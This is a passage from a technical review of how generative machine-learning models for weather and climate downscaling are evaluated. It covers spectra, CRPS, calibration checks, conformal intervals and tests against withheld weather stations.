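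*Algorithmic Hallucinations of Near-Surface Winds* (Annau, Cannon and Monahan, 2023) shows the problem of placement more directly. Annau and colleagues trained GANs to refine wind fields from a resolution of 80 km to about 10 km in three regions of North America, with a detailed weather simulation as the reference. They also trained the same generator on pointwise error alone. In the region around Florida and Cuba, this second network had a lower mean absolute error than the standard GAN (1.23 m/s against 1.43 m/s), but its power spectrum for the west–east wind was less accurate. Its power was wrong by a median factor of 3.2 across scales, against 1.03 for the GAN. Because these are medians, the errors could be large at almost half of the scales.

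Annau and colleagues write that their GANs place fine-scale weather "where it could be, but not necessarily exactly where it is". They regard this as an advantage for climate work, where users want the variety that a simulation would produce. But their models return a single map for each input, so the user sees one possible arrangement, with no indication that others were equally plausible.

Their spectra still helped find the cause of another error. The GANs had too little power at broad scales, and the team suspected this was because large weather systems sat in slightly different places in the coarse input and the simulation. When they trained the GANs with coarsened simulation output as the input instead, so that the positions matched, the shortage almost disappeared.

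Because a spectrum and a pointwise error can disagree this much, the choice of score can determine which model ranks first. *Beyond Pointwise Error* (Masquelier and Le Naour, 2026) compares five downscaling methods over France on pointwise error, local structure, the distribution of values, spectral error and the position of sharp edges. Daily reanalysis fields were reduced from 61 × 42 values to 7 × 9, and each method then reconstructed the fine fields. One method was a U-Net, a common image network, trained on pointwise error. Two others searched an archive for days with similar coarse fields and took a weighted average of the fine fields from those days.

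| | U-Net | Best archive method | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, pointwise error | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.159 |
| Temperature, spectral error | 32.2 | 15.7 | 117.8 |
| Rain, pointwise error | 0.163 | 0.273 | 0.213 |
| Rain, spectral error | 209.6 | 93.6 | 335.8 |

For temperature, the U-Net scored best on four of the five criteria, but an archive method had the best spectrum. For rain, plain interpolation had lower pointwise error than both archive methods, partly because many points were dry, but it had by far the worst spectrum.

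The archive methods' spectral success is weak evidence of skill. Masquelier and Le Naour acknowledge that these methods preserve the spectrum almost by construction, because they reuse real weather maps. A past day drawn at random would also have realistic texture, but it would contain no information about the day in question. The paper's spectral error metric compares each frequency on each day separately, without averaging over directions first, so even a random draw from the correct distribution would not score zero. The benchmark did not include diffusion models.

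### When the researchers choose the texture

In some generators, the output's spectrum comes largely from the input noise. *Resolution-free climate downscaling with likelihood functional flow matching* (Liu, Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) presents CD-FFM, a model that turns reanalysis data into 1 km daily temperatures for Norway, Sweden and Finland. The model starts with a map of random noise and transforms the value at each point using the coarse weather and data on the local climate. No information passes between points during this transformation, so the random part of the output gets its spatial pattern from the noise.

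The team trained five versions that differed only in the noise. With noise drawn independently at every point, the output had 13 to 47 times the observed power at a wavelength of 2 km. With a conventional smooth noise field, it had two to four times the observed power between 30 and 150 km, visible as blotches, and about half the observed power below 15 km. The researchers then measured how the spectrum of the observed detail falls with wavelength and generated noise to match, limited to wavelengths of 8 to 500 km. With this noise, the output was within a factor of about two of the observed spectrum over most of the range. The match shows that they chose the noise well, but not that the model can infer a given day's fine detail from its weather.

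Scores computed point by point barely reflected the bad textures. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is lower, and therefore better, when a forecast distribution is accurate and suitably spread. For daily mean temperature, it varied by only about 0.08 °C among the five versions, and the version with the smoothest noise scored best, although it was too smooth over flat land.

The final model matched the average spectrum, but its daily mean temperatures still varied too much from point to point within each coarse square. The interquartile range of the departures from the square's average was 2.4 times that observed. Liu and colleagues explain that the noise adds the same variability everywhere, while real fine-scale variability is concentrated in the mountains. If mountains have a variance of 10 and plains a variance of 0, a model that gives both a variance of 5 matches the average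 but is wrong in both places. Some of the apparent excess may come from the reference, which is interpolated from station data and may be too smooth where stations are sparse.

The noise also transferred poorly to rainfall, producing rain that was more fragmented than observed. Users can query the model on a 250 m grid, but Liu and colleagues describe anything finer than 1 km as a smooth continuation, because they have no observations at that scale to constrain it.

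### What other statistics add

An intensity histogram counts how often each value occurs, not where it occurs. Comparing histograms would therefore expose the error in (2, 2, 2, −2), which contains values that the true field lacks, but would miss the error in (0, 4, 0, 0), which has the same values as the true field in a different order. *RainAtlas* (2026), a rainfall dataset covering several continents, uses histograms alongside spectra because its coarse input represents heavy rain poorly. *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (2025) also uses both for New Zealand, and checks how rainfall changes as the climate warms.

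A field can match both the histogram and the spectrum and still have the wrong structure. For example, the eight-hour rain records (4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0) both have four wet hours of 4 mm each, and their power spectra are identical. But the longest wet spell lasts two hours in the first and three in the second, which matters if a drain overflows in the third hour of a wet spell. For longer records, *The Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a procedure that scrambles a series while keeping its histogram and spectrum. The procedure alternates between imposing the original spectrum and substituting the original values in rank order, until the spectrum stops changing appreciably.

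A variogram measures how much values differ between pairs of points. Averaging it over all pairs at the same separation adds little to the spectrum, because the variogram is then closely related to the covariance, and the spectrum is the covariance's Fourier transform. The variogram score that Cooper and colleagues use instead compares each pair of points separately. For each pair, it takes the square root of the absolute difference in the observations, subtracts the ensemble's average for the same quantity, and squares the result. With equal weights, (0, 4, 0, 0) gets a penalty of 16 when the truth is (4, 0, 0, 0). But (0, 4, 4, 4), which puts rain in every cell except the one where it fell, gets a perfect score because all its pairwise differences have the right size. The coarse average reveals this error, since it is 3 instead of 1. To save computing time, Cooper and colleagues calculate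 the score on averages over about 10 km, so it does not test their model's 1 km detail.

A model is less likely to reproduce the relations between variables by chance. In CorrDiff's case study of a cold front, the sharp changes in temperature and wind lay along the same line as the heavy rain. Marey and colleagues plotted temperature against humidity and found that CASPER reproduced the simulation's combinations without adding spurious ones such as cold, saturated air. This kind of check would expose a model that generated each variable with a perfect spectrum but independently of the others. It would not detect a 50 km error in the position of the whole front if the rain moved with it.

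Detecting that error requires a fine reference for the same day. *Precipitation Downscaling Using Foundation Model-Conditioned Diffusion* (2026) reports the Fractions Skill Score, which compares how much of each neighbourhood exceeds a rainfall threshold in the output and the reference, so a slightly misplaced storm still gets partial credit. *Extreme-Scale Super-Resolution of Homogeneous Turbulence from a Single Realization* (2026) measures how well the output and reference agree at each spatial frequency, and warns that they can agree closely on this measure even when the amplitudes are wrong.

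## Does the spread of an ensemble measure the real uncertainty?

The differences between the members of an ensemble seem to measure uncertainty. If 80 of 100 draws put the storm in the western half of the example square, the model implies an 80% chance that the storm is there. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives or implies match how often the events occur. If this model is calibrated, the storm should hit the western half on about 80% of the days with such an ensemble.

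The 100 draws alone can't show whether their spread measures the real uncertainty, because a developer could double the spread by doubling the random part of each draw, without any change in the weather. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. They call the concentration of the forecasts "sharpness", which anyone can compute without outcomes.

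Testing calibration requires true fine-scale values, either from observations or from a simulator treated as the truth. Climate projections often have neither. *GCD* (2026), which presents a diffusion model for refining the output of global climate models, therefore compares only overall distributions and makes no claim about individual events.

### Ranks, intervals, spread and CRPS

Suppose an ensemble of three gives 6, 9 and 15 mm for the western half, and the true value is 18 mm. The rank of the truth is the number of members at or below it, here 3. A rank histogram counts these ranks over many days. If the truth behaves like one more draw from the model, the four possible ranks are equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, the truth falls outside its range too often and the histogram is U-shaped. Too much spread produces a hump, and a constant bias produces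 a slope.

Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the truth falls within a stated interval, so 90% intervals should contain it in 90% of cases. The full range of a calibrated ensemble with M members contains the truth in (M − 1)/(M + 1) of cases. A three-member ensemble should therefore miss the truth half the time, so a single miss like this one is not evidence of a fault.

The spread-skill ratio divides the typical spread of the ensemble by the typical error of its average. In a calibrated ensemble, the draws follow the same distribution as the possible true values for a given input, with variance σ². Averaging only M draws adds a sampling error with variance σ²/M, so the expected squared error of the average is σ²(1 + 1/M). Testers therefore multiply the spread by √((M + 1)/M) before dividing, so that a calibrated ensemble scores 1. A lower score means the ensemble is too narrow.

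The variance formula matters for small ensembles. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) divides the sum of squared deviations by M − 1, which makes 1 the right target. *IPSL-AID* (2026), which describes a diffusion model for climate downscaling, divides by M, so a perfectly calibrated ensemble of ten would score about 0.95.

CRPS combines accuracy and spread in one number. For members x₁ to x_M and a true value y, the usual formula is:

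CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

In the example, the members are 12, 9 and 3 mm from the truth, so the first term is their average, 8. The pairs of members differ by 3, 6 and 9 mm. The double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 36, and dividing by 2 × 3² gives 2. The CRPS is 8 − 2 = 6 mm. For a single forecast, the second term is zero, so the CRPS is the absolute error. A single forecast of 10 mm would score 8 mm.

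The subtraction rewards spread only up to a point, because members far from each other also tend to be far from the truth. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest CRPS by giving the true distribution.

### What spread alone is worth

An ensemble can beat a single forecast on CRPS without adding any information about where the detail is. Suppose a single forecast's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its CRPS is its mean absolute error, σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ.

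Now replace it with a large calibrated ensemble around the same centre. A member and the truth vary independently, each with variance σ², so their difference has variance 2σ² and an average size of 2σ/√π. Two members differ by the same amount on average. The CRPS is the first distance minus half the second:

2σ/√π − σ/√π = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

Dividing this by the score of the single forecast gives 1/√2, a reduction of about 29%.

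Smaller ensembles gain less under the usual formula because the double sum includes each member's zero distance from itself, which makes the expected score (1 + 1/M)σ/√π. Compared with the single forecast's score, this is about 25% lower with 16 members, 6% lower with three, and 6% higher with two. A "fair" version of the formula replaces M² with M(M − 1), which restores the average reduction to 29% for any ensemble of two or more members. It would lower the score in the three-member example from 6 to 5.

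For other distributions the gain can be larger. Suppose the western half gets either 2 or 18 mm with equal odds. The blurred answer of 10 mm is always off by 8 mm, so its CRPS is 8. An ensemble split evenly between 2 and 18 mm is also off by 8 mm on average, but the CRPS subtracts half the average difference between members, which is also 8 mm, so the ensemble scores 8 − 4 = 4. This is half the blurred answer's score, although the ensemble contains no information about which half the storm will hit.

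If a generative model's CRPS is 25% below the absolute error of a conventional network, the whole improvement may therefore come from its spread. Giving the conventional forecast some spread too makes it a stronger baseline. Gneiting and colleagues did this for wind speeds at a wind farm. The simplest of their three forecasts used the latest measurement as its prediction and added each of that method's 19 most recent errors to it.

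### One outcome for each input

Testers usually have one true fine field for each coarse input, which is enough to check calibration on average. If a model gives an 80% chance of a western storm on each of 100 days, and the storm hits the west on 80 of them, the model passes this check. But the real chance may have been 100% on the 50 days with a sea breeze and 60% on the other 50, which also gives 80 western storms.

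A tester who thinks of the sea breeze can split the days and find the error. However, no two days have the same coarse field, so every test pools days that differ. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, point out that a single outcome does not reveal the distribution it came from, so nobody can test each forecast's calibration separately. Training has the same limitation, because a network that sees one fine field per coarse field can learn a spread only by generalising across similar inputs.

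The spread a downscaling model learns also describes only part of the uncertainty, because it leaves out error in the coarse forecast. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, a 2026 comparison on two extreme rain events, found that a diffusion model working from a single forecast gave the narrowest ensembles overall. When the diffusion model was applied to every member of a forecast ensemble, it improved on the spread of the forecasts alone.

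The total spread can also be too large. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026) refined each of ten 100 km forecasts to 30 km and got more spread than the physics-based 30 km ensemble it aimed to match. The network had learned its variability from pairs of unperturbed forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble gets its spread from deliberate perturbations.

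Realistic texture does not guarantee the right spread either. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) tested two diffusion models that added realistic fine-scale variance. Both had a spread systematically smaller than their error, even when the coarse input came from the same reanalysis as the reference. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) also found that its diffusion ensemble was too narrow. A model trained directly on CRPS came closer to a spread-to-error ratio of 1.

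In the worst case, all the members show the same false detail. If the training archive contains only western storms, every draw may show a western storm, whatever noise it starts from. Five networks trained on that archive would all have the same gap.

### What a flat histogram can hide

A flat rank histogram is necessary for calibration but does not prove it, as Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). Gneiting and colleagues simulated a version of his example. The true values follow a bell curve with variance 1 around a centre that changes every day. The forecast is centred half a unit too high on a random third of days and half a unit too low on another third. On the rest, its centre is right but its variance is 1.69. The truth tends to rank near one end of the ensemble when the forecast is too high, near the other end when it is too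 low, and near the middle when it is too wide, so the combined histogram looks flat. They also simulated a forecaster who ignores the day's conditions and always gives the long-run distribution.

| | Ideal forecast | Opposite biases | Day's conditions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 51.2% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.65 |
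| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Coverage barely distinguishes the three, but CRPS ranks them correctly. Even so, CRPS can be a poor guide to how much a forecaster knows about the day. In this set-up, a single forecast at the day's exact centre contains everything predictable about the weather but has no spread. Its expected CRPS is 0.80, the same as that of the forecaster who ignores the day altogether and gets only the long-run spread right.

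The spread-skill ratio has a similar weakness. Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 cases with 50 members each, where the members' variance over time was four times that of the truth. Spread still matched error and the rank histogram was flat, because the ensemble as a whole swung too far from normal and the two faults cancelled out in the averages. When the ensemble was far above normal, the truth tended to be among its least extreme members.

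In another simulation, the members had only 60% of the true variance. The forecasts passed the same checks, although they gave extreme events far too low a probability. A model with this fault could mislead a flood planner. Plotting how often an event occurred against its forecast probability exposed both faults, and comparing the long-run variances would also expose them.

Noisy observations cause the opposite mistake by making a good ensemble look too narrow. Suppose a large calibrated ensemble has a standard deviation of 3 mm and the rain gauge has an independent error of 4 mm. The difference between the ensemble average and the gauge then has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 mm, so the spread-skill ratio is 3/5 = 0.6. Dirkson and Buehner give the standard correction, which subtracts the variance of the observation error from the squared error (25 − 16 = 9). This works only if the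 gauge's error is known, since overestimating it would make an ensemble that is too narrow look adequate.

### A thousand samples for one day

Averages over many days can hide failures on the days that matter most, so Legasa and colleagues also examined eight days individually. They coarsened a 12.5 km regional simulation of France and north-eastern Spain to about 150 km for the input, and used the original fields as the reference. They trained on a high-emissions scenario and tested on a moderate one. For each of the eight days, they drew 1,000 samples from their own diffusion model, ParamDiffusion, and 1,000 from CPMGEM, an earlier diffusion model by Addison and others. They then averaged rainfall over blocks of 3 × 3 grid points and mapped where the reference rainfall lay above or below all 1,000 of a model's samples.

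Over the whole test period, both diffusion models had realistic rainfall statistics and power spectra. But on the day with the highest rainfall at any one grid point, the reference exceeded every CPMGEM sample by up to 54.9 mm and every ParamDiffusion sample by up to 50.6 mm. The single-answer network did much worse, with a shortfall of 148.7 mm, but a planner using either ensemble would still have concluded that the storm could not happen. On a day of drizzle, the reference was almost entirely within the range of the samples, though the samples varied more than seemed justified.

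The researchers conclude that none of the models consistently covers the most extreme events. Their choice of days weakens this evidence, because five of the eight were extremes of some kind. If every day had the same coarse input, the wettest of the roughly 35,000 test days would exceed all 1,000 samples from even a perfect model about 97% of the time, because each of the 36,000 values would be equally likely to be the largest and 35,000 of them are test days. The real coarse fields carry information about heavy rain, so the true figure must be lower, but we should still expect some misses on record days.

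Three other days, which an earlier study picked arbitrarily, don't have this problem. On one, the samples covered nearly the whole reference field. On another, CPMGEM missed an area of rain in the south that ParamDiffusion included, and on the third, some of the heaviest rain lay outside the samples. Three days are too few to estimate how often the samples fail to cover the reference field.

A model can also cover the truth simply by allowing almost any outcome, so Legasa and colleagues computed CRPS as well. Both diffusion models scored better than the single-answer network on all eight days, but some of that advantage would come from spread alone.

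A simpler model in the same study predicts a rainfall distribution for each grid point and draws every point independently, which produces fragmented maps. Yet at individual grid points, without the 3 × 3 averaging, its samples covered the reference more realistically than those of either diffusion model. Hamill had warned that rank histograms can be flat at each point even when the relations between points are wrong, and that combining points can reveal the error. For example, if a model draws 2 or 18 mm independently for each half of the square, both halves have the right probabilities, but half the draws are (2, 2) or (18, 18), which a histogram for the total would reveal.

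### Widening intervals until they cover the truth

If a model's intervals are too narrow, testers can use conformal prediction to widen them by the amount that earlier cases required. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) explains how this works with samples from a generative model.

To get 90% intervals, the tester starts with the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the samples. For each of n held-out cases with a known truth, the tester records how far the truth lies outside this range, using a negative number if it lies inside. The tester then sorts these distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the correction. With 19 cases, that is the 18th smallest. If it is 3 mm, the tester moves each end of a new interval outward by 3 mm, so 6 to 15 mm becomes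 3 to 18 mm.

The method assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the 19 earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 cases is equally likely. The new distance is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the model is bad, but the intervals will then be wide.

*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* applies this to brain scans. The researchers trained two extra networks to predict an upper and a lower bound for each pixel from the reconstructed image. They then used 689 held-out brain volumes with full scans to calculate how much to widen the intervals. The factor rose from 1.31 at twofold acceleration to 1.87 at tenfold, so the original intervals were always too narrow, especially for faster scans. After the researchers blurred the maps of interval width and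 actual error, the two had a correlation of about 0.9 at fourfold acceleration and above. Without blurring, the correlation was only 0.39. The interval widths are therefore better for finding regions with large errors than for finding individual pixels with large errors.

The guarantee applies to average coverage across pixels and patients, so a small lesion could lie entirely outside its intervals with almost no effect on that average. In the published examples, the intervals widened around several lesions, including a bright artificial one. But the bounds are computed from the reconstruction and, according to the paper, become unreliable if the reconstruction is confidently wrong. The cyst that Iagaru and colleagues pasted into the null space barely changed their network's output, so intervals computed from that output would barely change either.

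Conformal methods can also control how many errors go unflagged. In *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) mask the parts of surgical images that a user should not trust. They set the mask's threshold to miss no more than 10% or 5% of the badly reconstructed pixels. In tests on robotic surgery images, the mask missed 9.3% to 10.8% with the 10% limit and 4.5% to 5.3% with the 5% limit.

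All these guarantees weaken when new cases differ from the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-imaging methods, notes that hospitals differ in scanner strength, scanning sequences and patients, which violates exchangeability. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested seven engineering datasets and found that coverage stayed near its target on similar data, declined under a mild shift and fell sharply under a severe one.

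If the tester knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can help to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but only for conditions that appear in the calibration data. A team that calibrates rainfall intervals on observations from the 1990s has no exchangeable cases for the warmer 2070s. It could calibrate on a simulation of the 2070s instead, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated rainfall, not to real rainfall.

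## What can sensors kept out of the model establish?

Calibration tests for real weather need true values, which come mainly from sensors. A model that has used a sensor's readings can match them even if its map is wrong a few kilometres away, so testers keep some held-out sensors, whose readings they don't use to train, guide or select the model.

In *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first controlled benchmark of generative models that build weather maps from real station readings. They randomly divided 11,849 weather stations across the contiguous United States into three groups: 8,294 (70%) to guide the models, 1,777 (15%) for tuning and 1,778 (15%) for the final test. They then compared the maps with readings from the test stations at 360 hours, one from almost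 every day of 2023.

The generative model learned what weather maps look like from ERA5 fields for 2017–2022. For the hour tested, it receives only the readings of the guiding stations. It starts from noise, like the diffusion models described earlier. At each step, the software estimates the finished map, interpolates it to the station sites, and adjusts the map to reduce the mismatch with the readings. The final map is the average of 16 draws. Its grid is the same as ERA5's, about 25 km, so the test measures whether the model estimates values between stations accurately, not whether it can add finer detail.

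The classical comparison method, 3D-Var, starts from the ERA5 map for the hour itself and looks for the map that best balances staying close to ERA5 with matching the stations. The table gives the reduction in root-mean-square error relative to ERA5, averaged over temperature, dew point and two wind components.

| | Guiding stations | Withheld stations |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model, all stations | 49.6% | 35.7% |
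| 3D-Var, all stations | 49.7% | 33.3% |
| 3D-Var without the ERA5 map, all stations | 64.7% | 12.6% |
| Generative model, 1,000 stations | 69.8% | 21.7% |
| 3D-Var, 1,000 stations | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| Generative model with cheaper guidance, 1,000 stations | 80.1% | 7.6% |

A method that copied each reading into the map at its station's location and left ERA5 unchanged everywhere else would score 100% at the guiding stations and 0% at the withheld ones. The generative model's gap of 14 percentage points comes partly from such copying, since each reading contains instrument noise and purely local weather. But even a perfect method would have some gap, because a reading contains less information about places further away. Only the withheld column is relevant to someone who lives far from a station.

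The last row shows that a close fit to the guiding stations can be misleading. The full method passes the correction back through the network, so one reading also changes the surrounding area in line with the patterns the network has learned. The version that needs less compute directly changes only the grid cells next to the station. It fits the guiding stations better than any other method in the benchmark, but its temperatures at withheld stations are 8.8% worse than ERA5's.

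In *Satellite Observations Guided Diffusion Model for Accurate Meteorological States at Arbitrary Resolution*, Tu, Fei and colleagues (2025) used station readings both to guide the sampling and to score the maps, and their main results do not separate guiding stations from withheld ones. Guidance from stations instead of ERA5 cut the mean squared error of the west–east wind from 63 to 44 m²/s². That may be a real improvement, but the simpler method above would also score well on this measure. Tu and colleagues note that guiding by stations alone can introduce local discrepancies elsewhere in the map.

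Researchers use the tuning stations to choose the strength of the adjustment. If they instead tried 20 strengths on the test stations and reported the best score, part of that score would be luck.

### From neighbouring stations to an empty region

When a tester withholds stations at random, most of the withheld stations are still close to stations that guide the model. In *KiloDA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by withholding all 238 stations in a mountainous part of Shanxi, China. Another 1,102 stations outside that region guided their diffusion model, which had learned the structure of wind fields from a year of 3 km weather forecasts. The model reconstructed hours from January to March 2025 without a forecast or reanalysis to start from.

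The model's median error in wind speed at the withheld stations was 1.26 m/s, 19.2% below ERA5's and 15.4% below that of kriging, a standard interpolation method that weights nearby stations according to how similarity falls with distance. The model beat ERA5 at 66.4% of the withheld stations, so it did no better than ERA5 at about 80 of the 238. It was slightly worse than ERA5 for the strongest 5% of winds, which matter most for damage. The maps are averages of ten draws, which may have flattened some of the peaks.

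The choice of region favours the model in the comparison with ERA5. Zheng and colleagues drew the rectangle around a cluster of stations where ERA5's errors were among the largest 20% during the same three months. ERA5 would probably have done better in a region chosen without looking at its errors. The comparison with kriging is fairer because kriging's errors did not determine the choice. In a second test, the researchers withheld 100 scattered stations in high or rugged terrain, and the model again had lower errors than ERA5 and the interpolation methods.

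The comparison with kriging also shows how much harder real stations are to work with than simulated ones. When Zheng and colleagues took both the station readings and the truth from the weather simulator, their model's average error was 0.84 m/s, almost 50% lower than kriging's 1.64 m/s. With real readings, its error was only about 15% lower.

How much guidance helps away from the stations also depends on where the stations are. For one 32-hour windstorm, the researchers divided the area into nine parts and guided the model with stations from one part at a time. Averaged over the other eight parts, the results ranged from 10.8% better than ERA5 to 3.5% worse. Good results in one withheld region are therefore weak evidence about another.

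### What averaging contributes

An earlier test showed that a lower error at withheld stations does not necessarily mean better fine detail. In *Generative Data Assimilation of Sparse Weather Station Observations at Kilometer Scales*, Manshausen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) generated 3 km maps of wind and rain over Oklahoma, using forty stations to guide the model and ten to test it. They compared the results with HRRR, a US weather model that uses the same grid and is kept up to date with observations. The paper reports a root-mean-square error around 10% lower than HRRR's, although its published squared errors imply a reduction of 13% to 22%.

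| Mean squared error at withheld stations | HRRR | One draw | Average of 15 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| West–east wind (m²/s²) | 2.08 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| South–north wind (m²/s²) | 3.75 | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| Rain (mm²/h²) | 5.82 | 6.79 | 4.39 |

A single draw is little better than HRRR for one of the three variables, the west–east wind, and worse for another, rain. Nearly all of the improvement for the wind comes from averaging draws. The average scores best, but it is also blurred, as Manshausen and colleagues point out, so a user who wants a sharp map has to take a single draw.

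The ensemble was also too narrow, and the true wind often fell outside all 15 draws. The American benchmark did not test calibration, but we can use its errors to check roughly for the same problem. The average squared error of individual draws equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance among them. For temperature, the error at withheld stations was 1.71 K for one draw and 1.66 K for the mean of 16. The squares differ by 0.17 K², so the draws typically lie only about 0.4 K from their mean, compared with 1.66 K between the mean and the station. Part of that 1.66 K comes from the stations, but the draws still look too similar to represent the uncertainty at a station.

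Manshausen and colleagues also tuned the assumed noise in the readings for performance on left-out stations. If these were the same stations as in the final test, the results are slightly too favourable to the generative model. But HRRR had already used the wind readings of all 50 stations, including those withheld from the generative model. This leakage helps HRRR, so it makes the generative model's lower wind errors more convincing.

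### Ten thousand stations in Europe

Checking forecasts against sensor readings avoids most leakage because the readings don't exist yet when the forecast is made. *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling*, published by the company Jua in February 2026, describes a large test of this kind. Molinaro, Siegenheim and colleagues trained a diffusion model to turn 25 km reanalysis fields into 5 km ones over Europe. They then applied it without retraining to forecasts from three AI systems and two physics-based ones, up to 90 hours ahead, and compared the results with readings from about 10,000 stations from July 2024 to June 2025.

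The average of 16 draws had a lower root-mean-square error than the original forecast in almost every case. For temperature, the AI systems' error fell by 5–14% at short range and 2–6% later on. The reduction was smaller for the physics-based systems, and for the European centre's model it was close to zero after about 24 hours. For wind speed, most reductions were between 3% and 9%.

The improvement in CRPS was larger, often 15–30% at short range. But the original forecasts are single values, and adding a calibrated spread of 16 members around an unchanged forecast would lower the CRPS by about 25%, as calculated in the previous section. If the root-mean-square error of the average also falls by 8%, the expected reduction is about a third, and most of the reported gains are smaller than that. Either a spread that is too narrow or errors with heavier tails than a bell curve would explain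 the shortfall. Molinaro and colleagues did not calibrate the spread.

They also trained a network of the same design on squared error. For temperature, it had nearly the same root-mean-square error as the diffusion model, but a much higher CRPS. They conclude that the main benefit comes from learning a distribution of outcomes. The comparison shows that a distribution is better than a single value. It doesn't show that a diffusion model is needed to produce one, because they didn't add a spread to the squared-error network's predictions, for example by using its past errors. For wind, the diffusion model also had the lower root-mean-square error, which spread can't explain.

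### A point and a grid cell

A thermometer measures the air temperature at one place, while a 25 km grid cell represents an average over 625 square kilometres. If the station stood in a cold valley, an accurate reading would differ from even a perfect cell average. Meteorologists call this difference representativeness error.

Suppose a model's temperatures differ from the stations' by a root mean square of 1.5 K, and the typical difference between the temperature at a point and its cell's average is 1.2 K. If that difference is independent of the model's error in the cell average, their variances add, so the model's error is √(1.5² − 1.2²) = 0.9 K. More than half of the squared misfit would remain even if the model predicted every cell average perfectly.

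The difference between a station's point measurement and a model's grid-cell value can make an improvement look smaller than it is. In the American benchmark, the generative model reduced the temperature misfit at withheld stations from 2.38 K to 1.66 K, or 30%. If that difference contributed 1.2 K to each misfit, combined in quadrature with the other errors, those other errors would have fallen from 2.06 K to 1.15 K, or 44%. The 1.2 K is illustrative, and the true figure is larger in mountains than on a plain.

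Differences in altitude can have the opposite effect and make a model look more skilful than it is. A grid smooths out hills, so a station may stand hundreds of metres above or below the model's surface. *WeatherReal* (2024), a collection of station data for testing weather models, found clusters of warm and cold bias in ERA5 in the western United States that closely followed elevation. A simple altitude correction removes some of this bias. ERA5's producers use a rate of 4.5 K per kilometre to compare stations with their model, which gives a correction of 1.35 K for a height difference of 300 metres. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) corrected its temperature forecasts for altitude before comparing them with stations.

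Jua's network receives a detailed elevation map, but the paper describes only horizontal interpolation for the original forecasts. Some of the improvement in temperature accuracy may therefore come from correcting for altitude alone. An altitude-corrected forecast would have been a better baseline.

### Where the stations stand

Weather stations cluster where people live and can maintain them. The American network is dense in New England and California but sparse in the mountains and the Midwest. A plain average over test stations therefore gives most weight to places where many nearby stations guide the model.

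Huang and colleagues measured the effect of distance using each test station's average distance to its five nearest guiding stations. Within 10 km, all the leading methods reduced ERA5's error by about 40%. At 50–60 km, the generative models reduced it by about 25% and 3D-Var by about 17%. The median distance for a random location in the country is 48 km, so the generative model's gain at a typical place is probably closer to 25% than to the headline 35.7%. With only 1,000 stations, the generative models' temperatures and dew points became worse than ERA5's beyond about 150 km. At such distances, 3D-Var reverts to ERA5's values for that hour, while the generative model can only produce weather that looks plausible.

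Some places have no stations to check a model against. In one case around the Great Lakes, ERA5 overestimated the west–east wind at all 64 test stations along the shore, with an error of 5.1 m/s. The generative models reduced this error to about 2.4 m/s and also produced a coherent correction over the open water. Huang and colleagues caution that nobody can check the correction over the lakes.

Even on land, the test stations provide little information about the wind pattern between them. If 1,778 stations were spread evenly over the roughly 8 million square kilometres of the contiguous United States, they would be about 67 km apart. A narrow band of strong wind could pass between two of them undetected, and a model could invent such a band without affecting its score. Applying the variogram score described earlier to pairs of withheld stations would test some of the spatial pattern, but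 only at the distances between those stations.

### Readings that have already shaped the reference

Most stations also contribute to the reanalyses that models learn from. *WeatherReal* found that ERA5 often agrees better with stations where the network is dense. ERA5 may be more accurate there, but it may also match those stations because their readings went into it.

Station readings can introduce errors into ERA5, as Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) found in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*. They were looking for errors in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI forecasting model, by comparing its six-hour forecasts with ERA5. On about 7% of mornings in 2014–2016, the two differed by up to 5 K over an area of Ethiopia about 1,000 km across because of an error in ERA5. ERA5 had compared readings from some local stations with a forecast for a different time and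 treated the warmer readings as corrections.

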